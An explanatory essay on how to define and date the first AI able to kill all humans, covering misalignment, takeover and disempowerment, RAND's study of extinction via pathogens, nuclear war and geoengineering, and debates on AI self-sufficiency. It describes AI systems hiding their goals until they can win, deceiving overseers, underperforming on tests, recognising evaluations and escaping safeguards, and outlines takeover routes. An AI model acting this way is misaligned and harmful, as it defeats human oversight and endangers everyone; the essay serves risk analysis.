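# The first AI that could kill all humans: the problem of defining it, and the place of earlier weak systems

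## What is meant by an AI that could kill all humans?

An extinction-capable AI is an AI system that would succeed in killing all humans if it tried. Nobody has shown that such a system exists. Researchers and company heads argue about when one might, because many forecasts of human extinction from AI depend on the timing. The argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, acknowledged a non-zero chance that AI would kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from that week, noted that insiders usually give their estimates as a "p(doom)", shorthand for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe. Some count only the death of every human as a catastrophe, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, so two people can give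 the same percentage for different outcomes.

### Misalignment, motive and ability

Most of the worry concerns misaligned systems. An AI is misaligned when it pursues aims or acts in ways that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern systems instead of writing their behaviour line by line. They reward some outputs over others so that the system produces more of the rewarded kind, but what they reward can differ from what they want.

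The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risk, describes two experiments that show how training can produce behaviour that developers did not intend. In one, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. In the other, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. During training, nobody could have told whether the agent was aiming for the coin or the place, because both aims led to the same behaviour.

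Neither case involves malice or consciousness. Saying that an AI "wants" or "tries" to do something is shorthand for what its behaviour works towards. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) starts from the idea that a badly specified objective can produce dangerous behaviour in a system that has no hostility towards anyone.

An AI can also be hostile by instruction, pursuing a harmful goal because someone told it to. ChaosGPT did this in 2023 after its user set it the goal of destroying humanity. Solving misalignment would not remove this danger, because an extinction-capable AI could be perfectly obedient. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents misalignment and misuse as a dilemma for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. A misaligned system might take power from humanity, while a fully aligned one pursues human goals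 and will work towards bad outcomes if the people it serves are thoughtless or malicious.

The ability to kill is separate from the motive. A bus driver on a mountain road could kill everyone on board with one turn of the wheel, and the passengers are safe from the driver only because the driver has no wish to do so. A furious child in the back row may wish them all dead but is too weak to kill them.

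The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes nearly the same distinction in its conditions for humans to lose control of AI. The system would need sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gave it the opportunity. The last condition corresponds to being in the driver's seat. A skilled AI without internet access, accounts or permission to run code is in much the same position as a skilled driver sitting in row twelve. From here on, "ability" covers both skill and opportunity.

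Public discussion often shifts from whether an AI could kill all humans to whether it intends to. When Axios addressed whether doomsday is possible yet, it first answered about motive, writing that experts generally agree that Claude, Grok and ChatGPT are not plotting to end the world. Its next sentence turned to ability, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* on what today's systems cannot do.

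### Extinction, disempowerment and takeover

Extinction is the death of all humans. Sienicki and Sienicki use the word in this strict biological sense and point out that a catastrophe could kill billions of people without causing extinction. Some other definitions also include a fall in population to a level too low for recovery. Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not people survive. Takeover means that AI systems gain that control against human wishes.

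An AI takeover would not necessarily cause human extinction. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, defines takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power, excluding power they gain through deals with humans that they largely honour. It puts the chance of literal extinction, given such a takeover, at around 25 percent. Keeping people alive might delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. The notes are described in the text as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, and one reader replied that he could not put the chance of AIs caring even a little above 10 to 15 percent. Even so, anyone who assigns takeover and extinction the same probability is assuming that an AI that took over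 would almost certainly leave nobody alive, which needs a separate argument.

Disempowerment can also happen without a takeover. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could hand one decision after another to automated systems that seem more capable or more reliable. Each step may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which people could challenge a decision or change the arrangement. Humans keep formal authority after losing real influence. If they also lose the ability to reverse this, humanity is permanently disempowered, though it may still be numerous and prosperous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the erosion of control through over-reliance "passive" loss of control, and uses "active" for cases in which AI systems themselves undermine control.

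An AI could also conceivably cause human extinction without a lasting takeover. If it killed everyone while it still depended on power stations run by humans, it would soon shut down for lack of electricity, so any control it gained would be brief.

Writers do not carve up these outcomes in the same way. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, argues that before the century is out AI will have disempowered humanity for good, and gives extinction as an example, which makes extinction one form of disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki list biological extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints that can overlap, and define an existential catastrophe as the occurrence of at least one of them:

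E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

It follows that P(E) ≥ P(E_bio), so a probability of "existential catastrophe" is an upper bound on the probability of extinction, which may be far lower. The chances of escaping each of the three endpoints are not independent, because a single disaster may bring about several at once, so multiplying them does not give the chance of escaping all three.

### The first attempt, the first ability and the first deed

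Talk of "the first AI that could kill everyone" often runs together three events:

- the first attempt, when an AI first tries to kill all humans;
- the first ability, when an AI first exists that would succeed if it tried;
- the first deed, when an AI actually does it.

Logic puts few limits on the order in which an AI is first able to kill all humans, first tries to, and first does so. Barring freak accidents, killing all humans requires the ability to do it, so the act cannot come before the ability, and it may never come at all. The first attempt can come before the ability, at the same time, or years later.

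The first AI able to kill all humans, the first to try and the first to succeed could be different systems, years apart. Suppose that in 2029 a company releases system A, which could kill everyone but never tries. In 2031 a smaller, misaligned system, B, tries and fails, and in 2035 system C tries and succeeds. B made the first attempt if only misaligned systems count, but ChaosGPT made it in 2023 if an AI instructed to be hostile also counts as trying. Depending on the definition, the correct date could be 2023, 2029, 2031 or 2035.

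Even in a single system, the motive, the ability and the attempt to kill all humans can come at different times if the motive is hidden. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), which calls an extinction-capable AI the "world-killer", imagines an AI that its makers trained to bake cakes. Through a quirk of training, it actually aims for a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this aim 94 percent, and a bizarre crystal of no interest to any human satisfies it 99.9 percent. If the AI started making crystals, people would switch it off or retrain it. If it is clever enough to see this, it bakes good cakes and waits. It has the motive from the beginning, gains the ability later, and makes the attempt when it judges that it can win.

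In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario of how AI development might go, the United States uses a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, to industrialise quickly and build many robots. The AI is deceiving the people who rely on it, and once there are enough robots, it releases a bioweapon that kills all humans. The scenario gives a clear date for the killing, but not for when the AI became able to do it. That happened at some point during the rollout, while the government trusted the AI and the factories were being built.

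An AI could kill all humans without trying to. Redwood Research suggests that an AI which held all power and cared nothing for humans would probably kill them as a by-product of industrial expansion, much as construction kills the ants on a building site.

The first AI able to kill all humans is more likely to go unnoticed than the first to try or the first to succeed, because a system can have the ability without anything happening. The only way to observe the ability directly is to let the system try, so evaluators have to infer it from tests, which can mislead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models scored lower than usual on capability tests after experimenters told them that high scores would lead to restrictions, and leading models are starting to recognise reliably when they are being tested. The report warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected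 until a model is already in use. An unchanged system might also gain the ability after its release, because someone connects it to a laboratory or gives it new permissions.

Most experts think that no AI has the first ability yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, judged that current systems could not cause a loss of control, because agents failed on longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Some of its evidence on self-replication came from tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which were already old by then. In September, Axios still wrote "We're not there yet" and cited the report, though it added that AI agents had recently acted autonomously and maliciously. The judgement may well be right, but AI systems change by the month, and Axios was relying on evidence from before February.

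### Why people want to date the first ability

Until an AI is able to kill all humans, humanity's survival does not depend on what any AI chooses. A misaligned system may do terrible damage and kill a great many people, but the survivors can find out what went wrong and build the next one differently. Developers can defend a release by showing that the system could not cause extinction even if it tried. Once a system can cause extinction, they can no longer defend it this way. Humanity's survival then depends on the AI not trying, and somebody needs good grounds for believing that it will not.

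An AI that would succeed in killing or disempowering all humans if it tried has what people in the field call a decisive strategic advantage. A group of AIs may hold this advantage jointly even when no member holds it alone. The first critical try is the first time humanity's survival depends on an AI's choice in this way. "Critical" describes how bad failure would be, not how likely it is. Passengers' lives depend on bus drivers every day, and nearly all the passengers get home. The AI case is harder because people have long experience of drivers' motives and would have none of the motives of a system that had just gained this advantage. They would have to judge its motives from the behaviour of weaker systems, or from its own behaviour before it could have won.

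If a capable AI does whatever its operators ask, human survival also depends on the operators' choices. *Misalignment or misuse?* finds it plausible that no human can be trusted with that much power. Whether or not the AI is obedient, inability no longer protects people. If developers and governments knew when an AI would first be able to kill all humans, they would know how long they have to put another safeguard in place.

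Dung's first premise is that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and his second is that if people can build it, they will. Both premises are about whether AI will have this ability, and he defends them separately from the question of how such a system would behave.

Anyone who tries to put a year on the first ability soon runs into trouble with four expressions in the question itself.

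- "Kill all" leaves open whether a handful of survivors, or a population too small to recover, would mean that the AI had failed.
- "Capable" leaves open how likely success has to be, and with what access, what human help and against what defences.
- "An AI" might refer to one model, to thousands of copies of it, to several different systems acting together, or to a person who uses an AI as a tool.
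- "First" assumes a clear line that some system crosses before all others, which there may not be if ability grows by degrees or comes and goes as defences change.

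## What would killing every human require?

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon. The paper examines whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would ever try. It does not count the collapse of society or the death of most people as extinction.

Vermeer, a physical scientist who had proposed the project, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They looked for a counterexample by working through how an AI might exploit three dangers that people commonly regard as threats to the species: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

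### What RAND found

Nuclear weapons were judged the least likely route. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all the 12,000 or more warheads that nine countries hold, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. People live too far apart for the warheads to hit everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's usable farmland.

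With disease, the difficulty is partly arithmetic. If a disease kills a fraction d of a population N, the number of survivors is N × (1 − d). For eight billion people and a disease that kills 99.99 percent of them, that gives

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 survivors.

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, and even this disease would leave about two hundred times that many. It would have to kill 99.99995 percent of people to leave only 4,000. The additional people it would have to kill are a tiny share of humanity, but they are likely to be the hardest to reach.

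The calculation assumes that the disease reaches everybody. A disease that killed everyone it infected would still leave eight million people alive if it missed one person in a thousand. The RAND team thought that near-total lethality was probably achievable, and that the main obstacle was communities that would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find these people and infect them or kill them some other way. Vermeer's article calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. Judging by the passages in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the full report is more guarded, and the team could neither determine whether the scenario was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

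The third scenario was malicious geoengineering, or deliberate interference with the climate. Some greenhouse gases are much more potent than carbon dioxide, and Vermeer writes that enough of them would leave humans nowhere on Earth to live. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, even if an AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. The report calls malicious geoengineering "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of the starting hypothesis, but says that AI's part in it is unclear. The team found a way for anyone with enough factories and enough secrecy, human or AI, to kill everyone.

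Vermeer's team concluded that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but could not be ruled out. They judged the three methods mostly one at a time, but acknowledged that a capable enemy might combine them, so that no single method would have to reach everybody. They also noted that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster, whatever its cause. Omnicide, the killing of everyone, may also be getting easier over time, as the researcher Alexey Turchin argues.

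### Three abilities and a motive

RAND concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction in any of these ways: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help it, and the ability to keep operating without humans. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any one of these were missing.

The physical systems needed depend on the method, and might be missile launch systems or chemical plants. An AI that can only send messages has to reach them through people or other machines, so meeting this requirement is largely a matter of opportunity. A separate RAND paper on robotics raises the possibility that a single software update could put millions of robots under the control of hostile AI systems. If so, an AI with no physical means of acting could gain them within hours.

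Persuasion and concealment matter because the preparations would be large and slow. The AI would need people to build and deliver things without asking too many questions, and it would need the authorities not to notice. The more factories and robots it controlled directly, the fewer people it would have to deceive, so an AI with many robots and mediocre skill at deception might be as dangerous as one that was excellent at deception but had no robots.

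The objective is a motive, and an AI can be extinction-capable without it. RAND included it because extinction takes sustained, deliberate effort in all three scenarios, and the team did not think it could happen by accident. The four items make sense as a list of what must be in place before extinction happens, but a test of whether an AI is able to cause it should leave out the objective.

Anyone who used the list to date when an AI first had the ability could therefore pick a date years too late. The objective is also the easiest item to supply. ChaosGPT's user simply typed one in, while control of factories takes years to build up.

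### Surviving without humans

Every AI depends on people to run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the chips. There are two arguments that this dependence would stop an AI from killing everyone, and they rule out different sets of systems.

RAND argues that an AI trying to kill everyone would have to keep running until the last isolated communities were gone. In its report's pandemic scenario, the infrastructure that AI now needs "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. The AI would then stop running while those communities were still alive, with nobody left to pursue them.

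The writer Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten in 2023 that an AI could not pursue its goals once it had lost its power supply. He therefore thinks nuclear weapons and pandemics would be poor tools for an AI until it, or other AIs on its side, controlled the entire industrial base. It could wait until robots under its control did practically all industrial work, or it could invent nanotechnology, self-copying machines the size of molecules, which he calls "an industrial base in a can".

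Alexander's argument applies only to an AI whose goals require it to go on existing. An AI that wanted nothing except the end of humanity would have no use for electricity afterwards. RAND's argument applies to that AI too, but requires only that it keep running until the last person dies, which might take weeks or decades. So an AI does not strictly need to be able to survive forever without humans to count as extinction-capable.

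Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures what AI systems can do, has tried to turn the longer version into something people can forecast. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. If AIs were capable of running the whole chain but people still built and maintained the power plants, the population would not be self-sufficient, although she allows that the AIs might find some creative way to survive. In January 2026, she thought such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

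Cotra and Timothy B. Lee gave estimates decades apart in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, put the chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 percent.

Much of Lee's case rests on how slowly machines spread through the physical world. He once wrote about a company's sidewalk delivery robots when they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but the robots were still not everywhere. Humanoid robots would be harder to deploy, since they would need something like a human hand and would have to work for years without constant repair. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to the hundred million or billion robots that could replace people. He also doubts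 that the AIs would know enough. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads.

Cotra replied that robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies, and that the brains are improving. Chip factories are a bottleneck for AI companies, so there is money in training AI systems on the knowledge Lee thinks they would lack. A sufficiently general system could also learn an unfamiliar job as people do, starting badly and improving by trial and error. She added that very advanced AI might bypass humanoid robots by developing small self-replicating machines closer to biology. Lee's precedents are real, but they come from a period when human engineers did the inventing. He and Cotra disagree about whether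 the precedents will still apply when AI does much of it, and evidence from robot delivery carts can't resolve that disagreement.

If the AIs are not fully self-sufficient, it matters a lot how many people they still need. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI population going, though she would like someone to map the whole supply chain and count them. The number could fall as machines take over more of the work. Some of the remaining people might need no expertise, because they could wear cameras and earpieces and do what an AI told them. Lee thought that a society run this way would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, but that it too would take tens of millions of workers, since people would still have to be on site for jobs such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole.

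Cotra pointed out that if the number of people an AI needed ever fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. The AI could then keep that group as staff and kill everyone else. If it kept 10,000 people, it would have killed 99.999875 percent of humanity, but not all humans.

### Control instead of a weapon

A month after the RAND report appeared, critics who work on existential risk replied that it had set the wrong threshold. They objected first that RAND considered only three methods and gave no reason why an AI much smarter than its researchers would limit itself to those. They were also skeptical of attempts to predict such an AI's plans. They added that the report treated some ways AI might start a nuclear war as serious risks, and that these fell short of an extinction threat only because one nuclear winter would probably leave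 survivors.

Their main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. In 1940 Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered. On the critics' figures, killing about 0.01 percent of the population was enough to bring the country under foreign control. RAND's imaginary disease would have to kill more than 99.99 percent of humanity, whereas a conqueror might need to kill only about 0.01 percent. An AI might also win control partly by persuasion, or by hiring people with stolen money. Once its control was secure, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace, so on this view the ability that matters is the ability to gain lasting control.

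Defenders of RAND's approach can reply that the critics have changed the question. RAND deliberately limited the study to techniques that could kill everyone, and an AI that governs the world does not make a warhead more powerful or a remote island easier to find from the air. The Dutch example also has a weakness, since the German occupation ended after five years. An AI that didn't do what RAND described would need more time, and it would have to hold power for longer than most human conquerors have managed.

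Both sides have a point, but they mean different things by "succeed". If an AI must kill everyone in a single campaign, while people can still resist, RAND's requirements are the right ones. If success has no deadline, an AI that could gain lasting control is already extinction-capable, because it would eventually succeed if it tried. It would need to be able to survive without humans before it killed the last of them, but it could arrange this after taking control, by having people build the robots that would replace them.

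The patient route also includes unintended extinction, which RAND had excluded. Redwood Research estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover. Roughly 15 percentage points of that come from industrial expansion after the AIs have won, and most of the rest comes from the fighting itself and an active wish to kill humans, at around 4 or 5 points each. If these guesses are right, most of the danger of extinction comes after the AIs have gained control. But even Redwood's definition has a deadline, since it counts an extinction only if it happens within 300 years of the takeover.

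### Three places to put the bar

In these arguments, "kill all humans" can mean the death of every human, a population too small to recover, or permanent disempowerment. The first is the plainest meaning, and the one RAND's follow-up actions are meant to achieve.

A population too small to recover is a less definite threshold, because it is hard to put a number on it. Rodriguez's *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* examined how survivors would fare after catastrophes of various sizes. The table shows her judgements for a starting population of eight billion.

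| Share killed | Survivors | Rodriguez's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extinction fairly unlikely |
| 99.999% | 80,000 | Chance of extinction still below one half |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | Chance of extinction above one half |
| 99.99999% | 800 | Within the range of 100 to 1,000 that she gives for the minimum viable population |

The minimum viable population is the smallest number of people with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. Extinction would not be certain below that number. Rodriguez mentions that about ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from some 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. Genetic diversity also doesn't guarantee survival, since a group of 8,000 people could have enough of it and still starve.

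Other writers set different thresholds. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* offers the rule of thumb that a species is likely to die out once it falls below several thousand, which is close to Vermeer's figure for humans. Anthropologist Cameron Smith told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds could probably survive for many centuries. Rodriguez's figures range from 100, her lowest for genetic viability, to 80,000, the upper end of her range for the tipping point. Some forecasting tournaments avoid the argument by fixing a number of survivors in advance.

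All these figures also assume that nobody is hunting the survivors. Rodriguez is optimistic about large groups of survivors partly because they would be scattered, so that a drought or a bad harvest that finished one band would leave the others alone. She illustrates this with a toy calculation. Take 800 separate groups, each with a 99 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is

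0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000.

Her example has 10,000 people in each group, but the result is the same for the 800,000 survivors of RAND's disease if they live in groups of 1,000. Now suppose that an AI is still running and searching for them, with the same 99 percent chance of killing any given group. If whatever lets it find one group lets it find them all, the groups will survive or die together, and the chance of extinction is close to 99 percent. Rodriguez warns that her calculation understates the danger when the groups' fates are correlated, and a pursuer would correlate them very strongly. So a number of survivors that would be ample after a nuclear winter might be too few if an AI were still hunting them.

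If the definition requires only reducing humanity to a population too small to recover, some systems that could not kill the last survivors themselves would qualify. An AI that killed all but 5,000 people and then lost its electricity would fail RAND's fourth requirement, but it might still meet this definition if those 5,000 later died out on their own. An AI could therefore qualify long before robots can run the power stations, perhaps decades before on Lee's view of robots.

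A definition that includes permanent disempowerment covers more systems. Such systems don't need the means to kill billions of people, and they can keep depending on human labour as long as people obey them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while people still did essential physical work. Lee's society of workers with earpieces would also qualify if the workers could never get out of it, though he hoped that people would not put up with it. By his own estimate, that society could come at least a decade before robots replace people. Someone who counts disempowerment as "killing everyone" may therefore give a much earlier date than someone who requires every human to die, even if they agree about the technology.

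An AI able to kill every human also passes the other two tests, because humanity could then neither recover nor govern itself. The first such system therefore cannot come before the first to pass either of the other tests. Those two could be passed in either order. A system with a devastating weapon but no political skill might come first, or one that could run the world but had no quick way to depopulate it.

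## When does an AI count as capable of it?

An AI that has never harmed anybody might still be able to kill everybody, so a claim about its ability is a claim about what would happen if it tried. Evaluators already think about smaller abilities in this way. In the definition that *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes from philosophy, a machine learning system can do something just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". For extinction, the test becomes

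P(all humans die | the AI tries, in given circumstances) ≥ p*

where p* is the smallest chance of success that still counts as being able. The test has no answer until somebody specifies the circumstances and p*, and most forecasts leave both blank.

### What it means for an AI to try

An AI counts as trying to achieve a goal if pursuing that goal best explains what it does, and evaluators can check this by changing the situation. Suppose an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks in steps using tools, seems to be trying to shut down a power station. If that is its aim, it should look for the controls when the operators move them to another network, and carry on as before when someone only rewords its instructions. If it keeps sending the same commands to the old address, it was probably doing something else, and its failure is poor evidence about whether it could have shut the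 station down.

Refusals are poor evidence of inability for much the same reason. Developers train chatbots to decline harmful requests, and this training mostly changes what the models attempt, not what they would achieve if they tried. Users have often got round a refusal by rewording the request. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it successfully (performance), and tests record performance.

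Suppose safety training worked so well that nothing could ever induce the model to try to kill everyone. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a similar human case, in which someone with a pathological aversion to red sweets would take one if he chose to, but cannot bring himself to choose it. It seems odd to say that he can take one, so the example counts against defining ability as succeeding if one tries. There is still a practical reason to use that definition for AI. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can train it further, and a little more training has often undone a model's refusals. A model whose aversion someone else can remove should therefore still count as capable, even if the aversion is a reason to think it safe for now.

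The definition also has to account for luck. A program that prints random characters could, by chance, print a message that sets off a nuclear war. Any computer with an internet connection may have some string of keystrokes that would have terrible consequences, just as every safe has a combination that opens it. But a burglar who doesn't know the combination can't open the safe. Likewise, an extinction-capable AI has to be able to both find a plan that works and carry it out.

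*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, uses two bounds on a model's chance of success to separate ability from lucky guesses. If the chance is below the lower bound, which is very close to zero, the task is practically impossible for the model. If it is above the upper bound, the model can do the task reliably. Tasks between the two bounds are at the edge of what the model is learning, and its results on them vary a lot.

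For most purposes, a system counts as capable of a task only if it succeeds at a high rate; we wouldn't say that someone who is right one time in a hundred can translate. But no government could ignore an AI that would kill everyone one time in a hundred, so a sensible p* for extinction is probably so low that ordinary evaluations would dismiss a system that only just met it as unreliable.

### The circumstances

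Sienicki and Sienicki list five properties that decide what an AI could do in the world by itself:

- capability, or how well it does the relevant tasks;
- autonomy, or how far it can choose and carry out steps without a person's approval;
- access, or the tools, accounts and people through which it can have effects;
- persistence, or how long its activity can continue;
- strategic competence, or how well it copes with opponents who respond.

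They write the AI's potential to act as Π = g(C, A, X, P, S), with one letter for each property in that order (X is access), and don't specify the function g. They don't assume that every property must be high, or that more of one always means more danger. For the risk from a misaligned system, they add M for how far its behaviour departs from what people intended and W for how weak the safeguards are. A test of ability can drop M because it already assumes that the AI is trying, but it has to keep W because whether an attempt succeeds depends on who could stop it.

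Access can be indirect. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a system that only produces text has some influence if people follow its advice. It is less obvious whether to count only the access that developers meant to give. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes incidents in which models from OpenAI and other leading companies escaped their safeguards and test environments. If an AI can gain more access than it was given, the test should count that access, and the AI's chance of success then depends partly on its chance of escaping.

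The number of copies matters too. A company with enough chips can run thousands of copies of a model at once, and together they can do work that would take one copy centuries. More copies can also mean more attempts. If each attempt had a 1 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 69 would succeed is

1 − 0.99^69 ≈ 0.50.

Real attempts would not be independent, because people would be watching for another attempt after the first failed, and copies of one model tend to share the same blind spots. The calculation still shows that "a 1 percent chance if it tried" is incomplete without the number of times the AI could try.

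It is harder to decide how much human help to allow. If there is no limit, even a pocket calculator would pass the test, provided every government on Earth was determined to kill everyone and used it in the effort. But a test that allowed no help would leave out an AI's ability to hire, deceive or threaten people, which RAND thought an AI would need. A reasonable compromise is to count whatever help the AI could get for itself.

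The last circumstance is the state of the defences: how closely people watch AI systems, how quickly they can make a vaccine, how well they have secured their computers, and which other AI systems are helping to defend them. Since none of this is a property of the AI under test, the claim that a model "could kill everyone" is also a claim about the world in a particular year.

### A toy example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in year 0 the best AI would have a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone if it tried, and that the chance grows tenfold every two years. After t years the chance is

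p(t) = 10^−7 × 10^(t/2),

and it reaches a given threshold p* in year

t = 2 × log₁₀(p* / 10^−7).

| Chance of success that counts as "able" | Year reached | Chance × 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | 8 million |
| 1% | 10 | 80 million |
| 10% | 12 | 800 million |
| 50% | about 13 | 4 billion |

The last column is the average number of deaths per attempt, counting only the attempts that succeed completely. Two people could agree about everything in this imaginary world and still date the first extinction-capable AI more than five years apart, because one requires a 1 in 1,000 chance and the other an even chance. If the chance started at 1 in 100 million, every date would move back by two years, but the gap would stay the same. If the chance doubled only every two years, the gap would grow to about 18 years.

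A chance can't keep growing tenfold, because it can't exceed 100 percent. One way to flatten the curve is to assume that the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow tenfold every two years instead. The AI then still reaches 1 percent in year 10, but reaches 50 percent in year 14 and 99 percent only in year 18. The shape of the curve therefore changes the dates for high thresholds but hardly affects those for low ones.

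An AI's circumstances can change the date as much as progress does. Suppose a single copy that can only chat with the public has the 1 in 10 million chance, and 10,000 copies with money and internet access would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. A company could make that change in a morning, and it would multiply the chance by 1,000, as much as six years of progress does in the example.

The right value of p* depends on the purpose. A government deciding whether to allow a release would want a low one, and Turchin, writing with safety in mind, prefers the earliest plausible date to the median. A high value is better for estimating when an AI would think an attempt worthwhile, since an AI that expects people to shut it down after a failure has a reason to wait for better odds.

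The word "chance" is also ambiguous. A 10 percent chance might mean that the AI would succeed in one out of ten attempts and fail in the rest through bad luck. It might also mean that experts are 90 percent confident that the AI's plan cannot work and 10 percent confident that it would work every time. In the second case, more research could move the estimate to nearly 0 or nearly 100 percent without any change in the AI.

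### Turchin's "dangerous AI"

Some writers define the class by what the AI could cause, without setting a probability. Turchin's *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI* (about 2018) defines dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to create global catastrophic risks. He wanted to avoid arguments over whether a system has general intelligence. A dangerous AI need not match humans at everything and might not even pass a Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Turchin thought that lacking some human features could make it more dangerous.

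He described several ways an AI could meet this definition. It could act independently "in the wild", probably on the internet, and do better than humans at most tasks. It could help people with dangerous research, in biotechnology for example, or make existing weapons more effective. Or it could start improving itself and become far more intelligent. He considered this last case the most important.

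An AI might also work with a state. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, mention an AI's collaboration with a large nation-state as one path to a "singleton", a single power that governs the world. They also think narrow AI, meaning AI that is good at one kind of task, might provide a decisive strategic advantage. A large state already has an army, factories and perhaps nuclear weapons, so the AI would need to add much less than one starting with nothing. How much of the ability is due to the AI depends on how far the state would get without it.

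Turchin's class is wider than the class of AIs that could kill everyone. He and Denkenberger count the end of civilisation as a catastrophic outcome alongside human extinction, so the class includes an AI that could destroy civilisation but would leave survivors. It also includes AIs that cannot do such damage yet. An AI that can begin improving itself may be far from able to kill everyone, although Turchin thinks it might gain that ability quickly.

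Turchin thought most of these dangerous systems would appear at around human level, and proposed measuring how close they are by how much human work AI can do. This measure is convenient for forecasting, but it works better for some of his cases than for others. An AI that designs pathogens might be useless at nearly every other job. An AI could also do most office work and still lack the robots or access it would need for an independent attempt.

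### An AI that only gives advice

Suppose a sect wants everybody dead. It has a 1 in 100 million chance of succeeding by itself, and a 1 in 100 chance with an AI that answers its questions. (These figures are also invented.) The AI makes the sect a million times more likely to succeed, although it only produces text that the sect asked for.

Turchin's definition includes this AI because it helps people with dangerous research. The definition of an extinction-capable AI is less clear about whether it counts, because the fact that the sect could kill everyone using the AI doesn't mean that the AI itself could.

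One way to decide is to ask whether the AI could still succeed without the sect, if it had the aim itself and had to find other people to do the sect's part, none of whom want to die. If it could, by hiring some of them, lying to others and threatening the rest, it is extinction-capable. If it could succeed only with the help of a willing killer, the ability belongs to the killer and the AI together. This would be true of most systems that only give advice. An AI that takes a one-sentence order from the sect and then plans and does everything itself is extinction-capable, because the sect has supplied only the motive.

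Advisers are still urgent even though they fall outside the class. An AI that could kill everyone alone could presumably also do it with eager human helpers, provided that it was willing to work with them and they didn't get in the way. So the first dangerous partnership should come no later than the first AI that can do it alone, and may come years earlier. A partnership may also make the attempt sooner after becoming able to. An AI acting alone would have to acquire the motive somehow, but in a partnership the people could supply it, and Turchin and Denkenberger point to doomsday cults and "existential terrorists" who would. Forecasts of extinction from AI should therefore date the first such partnership separately.

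### Becoming capable without changing

Turchin writes of the "declining computational complexity" of omnicide, meaning that the intelligence needed to kill everyone falls as the means of doing it become more common. An AI becomes dangerous once it can manage the task, either because the AI has improved or because the task has become easier.

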